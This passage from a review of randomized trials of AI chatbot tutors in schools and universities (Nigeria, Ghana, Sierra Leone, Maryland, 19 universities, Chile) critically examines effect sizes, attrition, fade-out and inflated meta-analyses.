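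The program offered twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks in June and July 2024. Pairs of students shared a computer and talked to Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. A teacher supplied an opening prompt to make Copilot act as a tutor, then kept students on task without teaching the lesson. Comparison students got no substitute for these 18 hours of sessions.

| Outcome | Effect in SD (± two standard errors) |
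|---|---|
| Researchers' test, total score | 0.31 (±0.14) |
| English questions | 0.24 (±0.14) |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 (±0.15) |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 (±0.15) |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 (±0.13) |

The headline figure, 0.31 SD for the total score, includes questions about AI, which the sessions had introduced to the students. The 0.24 SD for English is a better measure of what the program was for. The school exam result is the most convincing, because the schools wrote the exam and it covered more than the six weeks of the program.

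The main weakness is dropout. Only 64 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the comparison students took the final test. When De Simone and colleagues gave more weight to test-takers who resembled the missing students, the effect fell to 0.19 SD on the English questions and 0.13 SD on the school exam.

They also calculated the best and worst cases for dropout, and the English effect stayed between 0.20 and 0.24 SD. This range is surprisingly narrow. To make the groups' response rates equal, they would have to remove about a fifth of the lottery winners who took the test, and removing the best fifth of a group normally lowers its average by about 0.35 SD. They did the calculation school by school, which may partly explain the narrow range.

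The result also depends heavily on one school, Idia College, which had a third of the students. Without it, the effect on the total score falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. De Simone and colleagues call this drop understandable because the sample is smaller, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and is not by itself a reason to expect the estimate to halve.

Even if the gain is real, 18 extra hours of English could have produced much of it. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher was the only cause, because tutoring in large groups usually achieves little. But the students also spent those hours reading and writing English, and any decent exercise that had them do this might have helped. The researchers suggest that future trials include a group with extra teaching but no AI.

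Students took both tests on July 11 and 12, right after the last session, and there was no later follow-up. De Simone and colleagues project a gain of 2.2 SD over a full school year by multiplying 0.031 SD per session by 72 sessions. That is more than Bloom claimed for human tutoring. The projection assumes that students learn as much in the 72nd session as in the first few, but the trial had only twelve. Students in Rajasthan gained about a tenth of the projected amount after 18 months of Mindspark.

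The World Bank (2025) published a reproducibility package for the analysis, which makes this trial easier to check than the one in Sierra Leone.

### Rori in Ghana

Rori is a free math tutor that works through WhatsApp on basic phones. It is more like practice software than Gemini is. Students work through a sequence of over 500 short lessons with practice questions, and those who struggle get a hint, then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to help interpret answers and questions that students type in their own words.

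*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori in 11 schools in Ghana run by Rising Academies, the school network that developed Rori. Five randomly chosen schools gave students a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, and the other six didn't. Regular math lessons were the same in both groups, so Rori students got up to an hour more math practice a week.

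Students took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Rori students improved their scores by 5.1 questions and comparison students by 2.1, an effect of 0.36 SD. Henkel and colleagues suggest this could equal a year of schooling or more, since the extra gain was larger than the comparison group's entire gain.

The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 implies. Henkel and colleagues analyzed 477 students as if each had been randomly assigned separately, but only the 11 schools were randomly assigned. If differences between schools accounted for 10 percent of the variation in students' improvement, the standard error would be about 2.3 times as large, and the result would just miss statistical significance.

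Dropout was uneven here too. About 30 percent of the Rori students and 20 percent of the comparison students who took the first test missed the second. Henkel and colleagues argue that this couldn't affect the result, because they measured each remaining student's improvement. But the students who left had lower starting scores and might also have improved less.

The test covered skills from grades 3 to 5, although students were in grades 3 to 8. Some older students had perfect scores from the start, so the test couldn't measure any improvement they made. The gain might also be smaller on harder math.

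Henkel and colleagues report only the first year and have no delayed test. Two later projects from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials of anti-poverty programs, could provide better evidence. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes plans for a 24-school pilot with questions from TIMSS, an international test. *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a much larger trial to follow a pilot.

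### What teachers add and who falls behind

The clearest advantage of putting AI into lessons is that students use it, which makes it more useful to a school than a better tutor that students ignore. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of students reached 12 hours. Ghahramani contrasts this with the 5 percent typical of voluntary education software, but the two figures measure different things. The 69 percent comes from attendance records, so it shows that teachers held the lessons and students attended. It doesn't show whether students would choose to use Gemini at home, or how much each partner in a pair did.

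Being in the room wasn't enough for everyone to benefit equally. The table uses the researchers' straight-line estimates of how the effect varied with students' earlier scores:

| Student's earlier score | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Copilot in Nigeria (total score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 SD above average | +0.45 SD | +0.46 SD |
| Average | +0.25 SD | +0.31 SD |
| 1 SD below average | +0.06 SD | +0.16 SD |

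In Sierra Leone, the effect grew by 0.195 SD for each extra SD of starting score (margin of error 0.074 to 0.315). A student who started 1 SD ahead of a classmate finished about 0.19 SD ahead in the comparison classes and 0.38 SD ahead in the Gemini classes. Neither of the Sierra Leone plans had listed this comparison, which would normally call for caution, but the same pattern appeared in the Nigerian trial. Students from better-off homes also gained more in that trial, perhaps because many poorer students had rarely or never used a computer before.

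By contrast, J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports that lower-performing students have often gained the most from older software that adapts to each student's answers, when schools used it alongside normal teaching.

Poor reading is an obvious possible explanation. In focus groups, 11 teachers in Sierra Leone said that students' poor reading and writing were an obstacle, and some complained that Gemini's replies were too long. Yet students with low reading scores didn't gain detectably less than better readers. Working in pairs may also have contributed. Nine teachers described pairing a strong student with a weak one, and the strong student may have done most of the thinking. The researchers couldn't test this because they couldn't link the shared conversations to individual students' scores.

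In later trials, Google and Fab AI plan to link what the tutor does to what students learn. Valdes Aspillaga (2026) registered one on math in grades 8 and 9 in India. In August 2026, the AEA RCT Registry listed another in India, on science, as ongoing.

The level of the lessons may matter most. Mindspark matches problems to each student's level, while the Gemini and Copilot lessons started from the grade's curriculum topic. One teacher in Sierra Leone said that some students didn't know their times tables. Gemini could have reviewed them, but a student who is lost may not know to ask, especially when a stronger partner is typing.

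## AI tutors in university courses

In the African trials, teachers ran the AI sessions at set times. Universities more often put a chatbot on a course website and let students decide whether to open it. In fall 2026, researchers released two large trials of AI in university courses. Students at the University of Maryland got lower grades when their instructors added a course chatbot, while students at 19 other universities scored higher on exams when their instructors designed AI tools for their own classes.

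### The Maryland study assistant

Maryland's Virtual Study Assistant is a chatbot inside the website where students find course materials and hand in assignments. When a student asks a question, it finds relevant passages in materials the instructor has selected and sends them to GPT-4o with the question. It answers directly by default, but instructors can switch it to a tutor mode that guides students toward the answer. Before offering it to all 40,000 students, the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*).

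In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe a fall 2025 trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose within each group who would add the AI tutor. Half of the instructors added it and half taught without it.

| Outcome | Effect among sections of the same course |
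|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Views of course web pages | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD |
| Participation in online activities | −0.90 SD |

Participation includes discussion posts, assignments handed in and quizzes taken. Across all courses, including groups whose instructors taught similar rather than identical courses, online activity fell by about as much, and the effect on grades was −0.29 SD, a borderline result (p < 0.10). Homework scores didn't improve and may have fallen.

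The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents didn't go to college, as for other students. This gap could be due to chance, because Liu and colleagues compared effects across several kinds of student and found little evidence of other differences.

### A large effect with little use

Only about 15 percent of the students who had the assistant ever used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that about 40 percent of those users used it for only one session, and that one or two science and math courses accounted for most of the use. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor mode on. Nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial therefore tested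 giving a class a question-answering chatbot and provides almost no evidence about tutoring with guardrails.

The low use also makes the results hard to believe. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, the loss per user would be:

−0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ −1.9 SD

A loss of 1.9 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 3rd percentile, and many of these students had opened the chatbot only once. For participation, the same division gives −6 SD, which is absurd. In the Turkish trial, plain GPT-4 lowered exam scores by about 0.19 SD. If the 15% of Maryland students who used the chatbot had each lost that much, the average grade would have fallen by about 0.03 SD, a tenth of the measured drop.

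So students' use of the assistant can't explain most of the drop. Either adding the assistant affected students who never opened it, or the two groups of classes differed for other reasons.

### What could lower grades without use

Liu and colleagues suggest that students used the assistant instead of their usual course activities. Their October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, describes this as a possible displacement of existing learning activities, while the version for an economics conference uses the more neutral phrase "reduce engagement". Some displacement surely happened. A student who asks the chatbot about a deadline doesn't need to open the course page, and users were more likely than non-users in the same classes to report asking their instructor fewer questions. But this kind of displacement affects only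 users, so the same arithmetic objection applies.

Another possibility is that an official chatbot made AI seem more acceptable, so students relied more on ChatGPT and other tools that the trial didn't track. L O L G O P (2026) relays this idea from the paper in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a blog post strongly critical of AI in schools. It could explain another of the paper's findings relayed in the post, that grades were lower even among students who never used the assistant. But it fits poorly with the homework scores, which didn't rise as they did in the Chinese study.

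Instructors may also have changed how they taught. Those with the assistant got guides, suggested talking points and a weekly email about how much their students used it, all of which reminded them of the experiment. If some posted fewer quizzes or discussion questions because students now had a chatbot, recorded participation would fall even if students worked as hard as before.

Another problem is that each instructor decides the grades. Grades often include credit for quizzes and discussion posts, so students who participate less can get lower grades without knowing less. An instructor who suspects that students are using AI might also mark more strictly. A common exam graded by outsiders would avoid both problems.

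Finally, 30 instructors is a small number. In an invented example, suppose instructors of the same course typically differ by 0.4 SD in the average grade they give, because some are stricter or get weaker students. With 15 instructors in each group, the typical chance gap between the groups is:

0.4 × √(2 ÷ 15) ≈ 0.15 SD

A gap of 0.29 SD is about twice that, which is unusual but not extraordinary. Restricting the comparison to sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but it leaves fewer instructors, so chance differences between them matter more. With six instructors in each group, the typical chance gap would be 0.23 SD.

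Bartanen argues that many of the paper's main claims are "at best, unsupported", and that its most important finding is the low use, which the abstract omits. With so few users, Bartanen would expect an effect near zero and considers it reasonable to dismiss the large ones. Dismissing them goes a little too far, because assignment was random and a university that adds a chatbot to its courses also gets any effects on instructors and non-users. But the trial can't show that talking to the assistant harmed anyone, and chance differences between instructors could account for much of the loss.

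Maryland has reached a similar view and is holding off on a wider release. Rice, who is also one of the paper's authors, said "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

Nie and colleagues (2025) found that students offered a chatbot in a very large coding class were less engaged, as in Maryland, though those who took up the offer may have done better on the exam.

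### Tools that instructors designed themselves

The second trial tested AI based on instructors' own ideas. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, recruited 42 instructors of applied courses such as statistics, data analytics and optimization. The trial covered 7,200 enrollments over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026.

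Before the lottery, each instructor wrote a proposal for using AI in a particular class. The proposal had to go beyond what students were already doing. An instructor could propose building a homework assistant around an assignment and the course materials, but not just letting students use ChatGPT on the assignment.

Among 30 classes that introduced AI, 25 had a guide to course content and logistics, 19 had a coach that asked questions and withheld answers, and 18 had a tutor for practice and exam preparation. Eight had role-play, in which students might defend a recommendation to an AI playing a demanding executive. Most classes combined several of these.

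All the instructors, including those waiting to start, got technical help, video meetings every two months, two in-person workshops and example instructions for chatbots. A university that told its staff to design something without this support wouldn't be copying the program.

### Why some classes had to wait

Li and colleagues grouped classes by subject and level and randomly chose about half of each group to introduce the AI immediately. The others had to wait at least one term. This delayed start lets every instructor try their idea eventually. It also means the instructors who waited were just as interested in AI and had also written a plan, so enthusiasm alone can't explain a difference between the two sets of classes.

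Every waiting instructor introduced AI the next time they taught, which left no untreated group for later comparisons. The design can therefore measure the effect of a first term with AI, but it provides little evidence about what students still know a year later.

Exams differ between courses, so the researchers couldn't just compare the two groups' scores. They compared each class with the same instructor's earlier terms of the same course. An invented example shows how this works:

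| | Earlier terms | Trial term | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class with AI | 72 | 77 | +5 |
| Waiting class | 80 | 82 | +2 |

The class with AI scored lower than the waiting class in the trial term, but it improved by 3 points more. If the standard deviation is 12 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 SD. This is the difference-in-differences method from the Chinese study, but here a lottery decided which classes got AI first. Comparing improvements keeps an instructor's usual strictness or students' growing use of ChatGPT from distorting the result.

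The trial's weakest point is its assumption that an instructor's exams stayed about equally hard, or at least that any change was similar in both groups. Instructors knew whether they were teaching with AI, and dozens of the paper's authors helped design the tools being tested. An instructor who hopes a new tool works could unintentionally write a slightly easier exam or grade more generously. The researchers limited this risk by having instructors choose their measures before the lottery and by using scores without a curve.

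### Higher exam scores

| Outcome | Student-level effect (95% range) | Class-level effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam scores | +0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) | +0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51) |
| Engagement | −0.07 SD (−0.35 to 0.20) | −0.05 SD (−0.27 to 0.16) |
| Satisfaction | −0.11 SD (−0.31 to 0.10) | −0.10 SD (−0.29 to 0.10) |

The exams were in person and proctored, mostly on paper, so they measured what students could do without AI.

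The student-level analysis uses individual scores, but for classes with AI it includes only the students who agreed to share their data, 79 percent on average. If weaker students refused more often, classes with AI would look better than they were. The class-level analysis avoids this problem because it uses each class's average and spread, which cover everyone enrolled. Its estimate of 0.26 SD is therefore safer, although this analysis wasn't in the original plan.

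Both ranges come close to zero, so the gain could be small. It also looks more impressive than it is when Li and colleagues compare it with the median of 0.10 SD in Kraft's collection of education trials. Kraft's figure is for standardized tests, whereas these instructors tested students in the same courses they built the tools for, and some tools generated practice exams.

Engagement meant whatever each instructor had recorded, such as attendance, finished homework or time on the course website. These measures are too mixed to detect small changes, but their range is hard to reconcile with a drop like the 0.90 SD in Maryland.

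Students were also no more satisfied with the course than earlier students had been, judging by the ordinary course evaluations. But in a survey that about 40 percent of students in AI classes answered, 16 times as many said the AI had improved their experience as said it had made it worse.

### Classes left out of the analysis

The trial covered 67 class-terms (one class in one term), but the analysis of exam scores uses only 44 of them:

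| Reason for exclusion | Class-terms | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Students could have used AI during the exam | 10 | 869 |
| Major change to the curriculum or assessment | 6 | 972 |
| Change of instructor | 4 | 383 |
| Instructor barely used the planned AI, or not at all | 2 | 186 |
| Missed the lottery because of a classification error | 1 | 22 |

The largest group of exclusions, ten class-terms, wasn't in the preregistered plan. There was a good reason to exclude them, but the result without them is only just statistically significant. The researchers got similar results from twelve versions of the analysis, but these all excluded the same class-terms and differed in statistical method.

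Excluding classes whose curriculum or instructor changed is reasonable when each class is compared with its own past. Excluding them could still bias the result if these changes happened more often in one group, for example because adding AI led instructors to rewrite their assessments.

The analysis left out two classes that didn't properly introduce AI. One instructor ran out of time to make the tool accurate enough, and another didn't tell students enough about it. An intent-to-treat estimate should include both classes. Some of the twelve versions of the analysis do include them and adjust for the missing AI. Their results are similar, which suggests that leaving the classes out matters little.

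### Advice for students in Chile

In Maryland and the 19-university trial, random assignment decided which classes had AI. Two trials in Chile kept the tool the same and varied what students were told about it. For one of them, Gallegos built an assistant for an econometrics course at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, using lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions from ten earlier semesters. All students in the seven sections could use it. *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports the effect of sending some of them extra emails.

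Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of students got three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Before the final exam, about half of the students, chosen in a new lottery, got three emails about how to use it. These later emails recommended working through problems step by step, supplied prompts for practice questions and feedback, and told students to check the answers.

| | Encouragement before the midterm | Advice before the final |
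|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, without the emails | 51% | 49% |
| Increase in use from the emails | 11 points | 11 points |
| Effect on exam grade (± two standard errors) | 0.05 SD (±0.23) | 0.22 SD (±0.20) |

The advice also raised the share of students who passed the final from 65 to about 77 percent. Business students took a two-part exam, and their scores rose on the questions that required written reasoning but hardly changed on the multiple-choice questions.

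Gallegos concludes that learning depends less on whether students adopt the assistant than on how they use it. The evidence that how they use it matters is stronger than the evidence that adoption matters less. Encouragement persuaded only about one student in nine to start using the assistant. Even if each of those students had gained 0.5 SD, the average effect would have been about 0.06 SD, far too small for this trial to detect. So the midterm result doesn't show that using the assistant was useless.

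The result for the advice is more useful, but it is unclear how the advice worked. The emails added 10 percentage points to the share of students who reported using the assistant much like a tutor. If the whole gain came from those additional students, each would have gained about 2 SD, which is as implausible as the loss per user in Maryland. The advice must therefore have helped other students too. Those who already used the assistant as a tutor may have become better at it, and some students probably applied the advice to ChatGPT or similar tools, which 95 percent were using anyway. The emails may also have prompted some students to do more practice questions.

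Gallegos accepts that the emails could have changed study habits directly, and treats the result as the effect of the whole package. For a university that wants better exam results from a few emails, exactly how they work may not matter much. All the data on use come from short surveys attached to the exams. Some students in the comparison group also saw the advice, which would normally make the measured effect smaller.

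### Whether instructor design explains the contrast

Li and colleagues contrast their results with Maryland's and argue that the key difference is who designed the AI. In their account, instructors know where their students struggle, while a central tool treats every course alike. This is plausible, but the two trials also differ in almost every other respect:

| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
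| AI | One assistant, usually answering directly | Different tools, often asking for an attempt first |
| Preparation | How-to guides and weekly emails | A written plan, meetings and workshops |
| Courses | Many subjects | Applied science and math |
| Measure | Final grades | Proctored exams |
| Comparison | Other instructors of the same or similar courses | The same instructor's earlier terms, and waiting classes |

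The estimate for all courses in Maryland and the estimate for classes in the 19-university trial differ by 0.55 SD. If the margins of error are right, chance alone probably didn't produce the whole gap. But a single unlucky draw of instructors in Maryland could have produced much of it, and a difference between grades and exams could have added more. That would leave less of the gap for instructor design to explain.

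Maryland's tool wasn't entirely central either, since instructors could choose its materials and switch it to tutor mode, though most kept the default. Perhaps it matters more that an instructor has a definite plan for the AI than who built it. In the larger trial, most instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before getting the answer. A university could build that requirement into a central tool.

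The trials don't clearly differ in how much students used the AI. Of the 25 instructors whom Li and colleagues interviewed, 13 described uneven use. One said students ignored the AI unless using it earned bonus points or was required for class. If only half of the students used a tool enough to benefit, each of those students would have gained about 0.5 SD, a large but not absurd gain. Six instructors also noticed changes in how students sought human help, such as fewer emails or visits to office hours. Some Maryland students reported the same, so less contact with instructors doesn't necessarily mean less learning.

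Neither trial randomly varied who designed the AI, and Li and colleagues had too few classes to tell which tools worked best. Instructor design is therefore one of several possible explanations. The advice given in the Chilean trials may be another, since it made a difference even though everyone used an assistant built by the same instructor. To separate the two, researchers could give some instructors time and support to design a tool, give others a finished tool from a colleague who teaches the same course, and have students in both groups take the same proctored exam.

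## Where gains hold, fade or reverse across the trials

The estimated effects of AI tutors range from a loss of 0.29 SD in Maryland's university courses to a gain of 0.63 SD in two physics lessons at Harvard. The trials differed in what the AI did, how much students used it, what the comparison group had instead, and how and when researchers tested both groups. Any of these differences could explain the range.

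| Trial | What the other students had | Who starts the conversation | Use | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4, Turkey | Textbook and notes | Student | About 15 minutes a session | Immediately | −0.19 SD |
| GPT-4 with guardrails, Turkey | Textbook and notes | Student | Slightly longer | Immediately | −0.01 SD |
| ChatGPT, Middlebury | A short text and web search | Student | 70% of students | Immediately / a week later | 0.28 / 0.21 SD |
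| Textbook tutor, Berlin | The textbook | Student | Up to 25 minutes | Immediately | 0.34 SD |
| Physics tutor, Harvard | An active-learning class | Lesson plan | Median of 49 minutes | Immediately | 0.63 SD |
| StudentBench | Unrelated videos | Session plan | One hour | Immediately | About 0.3 SD |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee (second year) | Usual remedial sessions, often with software | Student | Median student wrote in 14% of exercise sessions | End of year | 0.08 SD |
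| NUMI, Tennessee | Worked solutions | Tutor, after a mistake | 2.3 walkthroughs in one class | About a week later | +3 points |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Ordinary lessons | Teacher | 69% reached 12 hours | Within five days | 0.26 SD |
| Copilot, Nigeria | No extra sessions | Teacher | Up to 18 hours | Right after the last session | 0.24 SD (English) |
| Rori, Ghana | Regular lessons only | Tutor | Up to an hour a week | End of first year | 0.36 SD |
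| Course assistant, Maryland | Similar courses without it | Student | 15% ever used it | Final grades | −0.29 SD |
| Instructors' own tools, 19 universities | Courses still waiting for AI | Varied | Uneven | Course exams | 0.26 SD |

The table leaves out trials in which every student had a chatbot, such as those in Chile and Taipei, and trials in which the AI's help reached students through a human tutor. The NUMI result is for students who had to follow the mastery rule.

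Differences between rows are only hints. A lottery decided which students in Benin City got Copilot, but Copilot was not randomly assigned to Nigeria, nor Khanmigo to Tennessee. Trials that randomly varied one feature, or measured the same students in several ways, give better evidence.

### When the AI does the work

The Turkish trial randomly assigned classes to plain GPT-4 or to GPT-4 with guardrails, and the classes with guardrails scored 0.18 SD higher on a later test. It is one of four steering experiments where Contractor and Reyes found a benefit, and in these four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD.

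The largest of these gains comes from an experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. Students who had an AI assistant and a structured sequence of prompts scored 0.86 SD higher than students with only the lecture slides, while those who had the assistant without the prompts scored 0.09 SD higher. Each group had about 30 students, so the true difference could be much smaller.

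In Munich, Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned programming students to do a 90-minute exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the students without AI. This analysis covers only 275 of the 452 students who were randomly assigned.

These experiments provide good evidence that students can learn less when AI does the work, but weaker evidence that withholding answers helps them learn more. In both Turkey and Munich, students who used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had no AI. At Middlebury, ordinary ChatGPT raised scores even though it could have written the whole essay.

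### When use is part of the lesson

All three negative estimates in the table come from trials where students had to start the conversation, and every estimate is positive where a teacher, a lesson plan or the tutor started it. This is weak evidence that who starts the conversation matters, because the scheduled sessions in Nigeria and Ghana also gave students extra study time. The Turkish students used their chatbots in scheduled sessions too, and plain GPT-4 still lowered their scores, so scheduling gets students to use a tutor but doesn't guarantee that they learn more.

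No trial in the table compared classes that had scheduled chatbot sessions with classes that could use the same chatbot whenever they liked. The closest randomized evidence is about practice software in Uttar Pradesh, where supervisors greatly increased practice and raised scores by 0.33 SD. In two US districts, helpers for the AI reading tutor added only a few minutes of use a week, and reading scores didn't improve.

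Low use can keep an effect close to zero, but it doesn't explain why Maryland's was so negative.

### When the alternative is weak

StudentBench, which randomized all its groups, shows how much an AI tutor's measured benefit depends on what it is compared with. With the same AI and tests in both comparisons, the AI tutors' students gained 6.15 points more than the video group but about as much as the human tutors' students. In the UK trial of LearnLM, the supervised AI's lead on the first question of the next topic was 10 points over written hints and 5.5 points over human tutors.

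The gains in Nigeria were probably larger because comparison students got no extra English. The comparison was stronger in the NUMI trial, where students got a worked solution after each mistake, which is useful help in itself. But Harvard's physics class was also a strong alternative, and the AI's advantage there is the largest in the table.

### When the test is narrow, or comes early

Each test in the Harvard trial covered a single lesson. In the 1982 meta-analysis of human tutoring, effects were about three times as large on narrow tests as on standardized ones. If the same ratio held for the Harvard trial, its effect of 0.63 SD would be about 0.20 SD on a standardized test. This is a guess, because the trial didn't include one.

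A trial that measures the same students in several ways can show how much the result depends on the measure. Contractor and Reyes describe one by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions, some of them with an AI that could write code. The AI group did 1.67 SD better than the group without AI during training, but 0.05 SD worse on an unassisted test right afterward. A week later, the AI group was 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, though this result is borderline.

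The choice of test mattered less in Nigeria, where the effect was 0.24 SD on the researchers' English questions and 0.21 SD on the school's own exam. At Middlebury, a week's delay made no clear difference.

### Why gains fade

Researchers often describe fade-out with a persistence rate:

persistence rate = effect at a later test ÷ effect when the program ended

Students who received Saga's human tutoring in Chicago kept about 80 percent of their gain (0.23 ÷ 0.28) after a year or two. Students who used the homework software ASSISTments kept perhaps 50 percent after a year, but that figure comes from comparing two separate trials in different states.

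Reviews of many programs find that fade-out is common. Hart, Bailey and colleagues, in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, found it for both kinds of skill, especially when the initial effect was large. This is a reason for caution about the largest effects in the table. Very large initial estimates may also be partly due to luck or a narrow test, and that part of the gain would not benefit students a year later.

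It is hard to predict which programs will have lasting effects. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, an analysis of 87 randomized trials, notes that earlier attempts to identify the features of such programs had produced few reliable answers.

Students may forget what they learned or fail to apply it to new topics, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects*. But an advantage can also disappear when nobody forgets anything, because the comparison students catch up. Suppose a tutor teaches some students fractions in March:

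1. In April, the tutored students are ahead.
2. In May, the teacher covers fractions with the whole class, and the other students learn them too.
3. In June, everyone gets the same lessons on decimals. The teacher sets the pace for the class as a whole, so the tutored students can't use their head start to move on faster.

Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied programs for students at risk of doing badly at school in *On the Mechanisms of Intervention Effect Fade-Out*. An earlier version, *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, drew on 677 effects from 42 studies. It found support for the idea that other students catch up while those who had the program can't take advantage of their lead. Parents and schools might also give students less help once a program has improved their results.

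In a randomized trial, the comparison group shows where the tutored students would have been without the tutor. If that group has caught up a year later, the tutored students learned fractions two months earlier but ended up no better at math. Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* calls it misleading to see this as good news on the grounds that the other students have learned the material too.

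Losses can fade in the same way, if students who copied answers catch up when they return to the topic before final exams. But in the Chinese county, losses grew over time, perhaps because students kept copying.

### How long researchers have waited

The chatbot trials described so far tested students at these points:

- **Immediately or within a day:** Turkey, Berlin, Harvard, StudentBench and Nigeria
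- **Within five days:** Sierra Leone, and the English schools that compared a chatbot with note-taking
- **About a week later:** Middlebury, NUMI and the children learning to program
- **Two weeks later:** the experiment with 50 undergraduates who wrote essays
- **At the end of a term or school year:** Tennessee, Maryland, the 19 universities and Chile

Students took the end-of-term and end-of-year tests after months of using the AI, and most had access to it until shortly before the test. These tests therefore measure what students knew at the end of a program, not how much they retained afterward.

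None of these trials tested students months after taking the AI away. If 80 percent of the gain in Sierra Leone lasted for a year, as it did with Saga's tutoring, students would still be 0.21 SD ahead. If the other classes caught up completely, the classes with Gemini would have no advantage left. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, whether what students learned from a chatbot makes the next topic easier, or whether students who got used to asking for answers keep doing so.

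### An average of 14 experiments

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 randomized experiments with students, not including their own, and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a 95 percent range from 0.08 to 0.29. They required an unassisted test, at least 50 participants and a comparison group without AI, and excluded studies that compared AI with an active alternative such as human tutoring. These rules make the average more trustworthy than most, but the experiments it combines still differ greatly.

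The method first combines each study's results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise results. The two Turkish estimates combine to roughly −0.06 SD because the one for GPT-4 with guardrails is more precise. The overall average therefore doesn't show the difference between the two chatbots.

Half of the experiments had fewer than 200 students, and four involved medical or dental training. Three of those four had some of the larger effects, between 0.40 and 0.67 SD. In two experiments at a Chinese high school, Dai and colleagues gave students AI feedback on physics homework for five weeks. The effects on the end-of-term exam were between 0.03 and 0.21 SD, and none was statistically significant.

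The pool doesn't include the trials at Harvard, in Tennessee, in Maryland or at the 19 universities. It mainly shows what students learn from short periods with AI when researchers make sure they have time to use it. Its average effect of 0.19 SD is close to the 0.16 to 0.21 SD for large human tutoring programs, but the human tutoring figures come from standardized tests and most of the pool's results don't.

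### Much larger averages for ChatGPT

Several meta-analyses report far bigger gains. *A Meta-Analysis of ChatGPT's Influence on Learning Achievement* (Doo and Park, 2026) found an average gain of 0.57 SD in 22 publications. Deng and colleagues found 0.70 SD in 62 studies, Wang and Fan 0.87 SD in 51, and Zhang, in *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?*, 1.19 SD in 52. An effect of 0.87 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 81st.

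The journal retracted Wang and Fan's May 2025 paper on April 22, 2026, because discrepancies had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* had reported many errors in the data taken from the original studies.

The problems go well beyond one paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education by Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor. All 39 meta-analyses had found substantial benefits. O'Neill examined 14 of them and found impossible statistics, references to papers that don't exist, and other errors. Other researchers had cited those 14 papers more than 3,000 times.

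Even without such errors, there are three reasons why the averages are too high.

**Some students had ChatGPT during the test.** In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) re-examined the studies behind two of the meta-analyses. They found this problem in 7 of the 63 comparisons used by Deng and colleagues and 8 of the 46 they checked from Wang and Fan. In one comparison, some students translated a text with ChatGPT while the others translated by hand. The result reflects ChatGPT's ability to translate, so it can't show whether the students who used it learned to translate.

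**Many comparisons were weak.** Barshay describes a study in which nursing students had three hours a week of study with an instructor and AI, while the comparison students had no study sessions. Lawson and colleagues checked whether the groups in each of the 63 comparisons in Deng's meta-analysis had similar teaching, similar practice for the test and equal time. Only 6 comparisons clearly passed all three checks. At least 20 clearly failed one, and many others included too little information to tell. In 18 of the 19 cases where the teaching methods clearly differed, the difference favored ChatGPT.

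**Successful studies are easier to publish.** In a hypothetical example, 100 teams each test a chatbot that truly raises scores by 0.10 SD, with 30 students in each group. With groups this small, chance typically moves the result by about 0.26 SD, so a measured gain must be about 0.5 SD or more to be statistically significant. About six teams would measure a gain that large by luck. If journals published only those six results, the published average would be about 0.6 SD, six times the true effect.

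Real journals aren't that selective, but the bias seems to be large. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and colleagues reanalyzed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, including studies of older kinds of AI. After they adjusted for publication bias, the average effect fell by about two-thirds, to 0.20 SD, with a range from zero to 0.32. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 SD, so the average is almost useless for predicting a particular tutor's effect. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* made the same kind of adjustment to Wang and Fan's data, and the evidence of a benefit disappeared.

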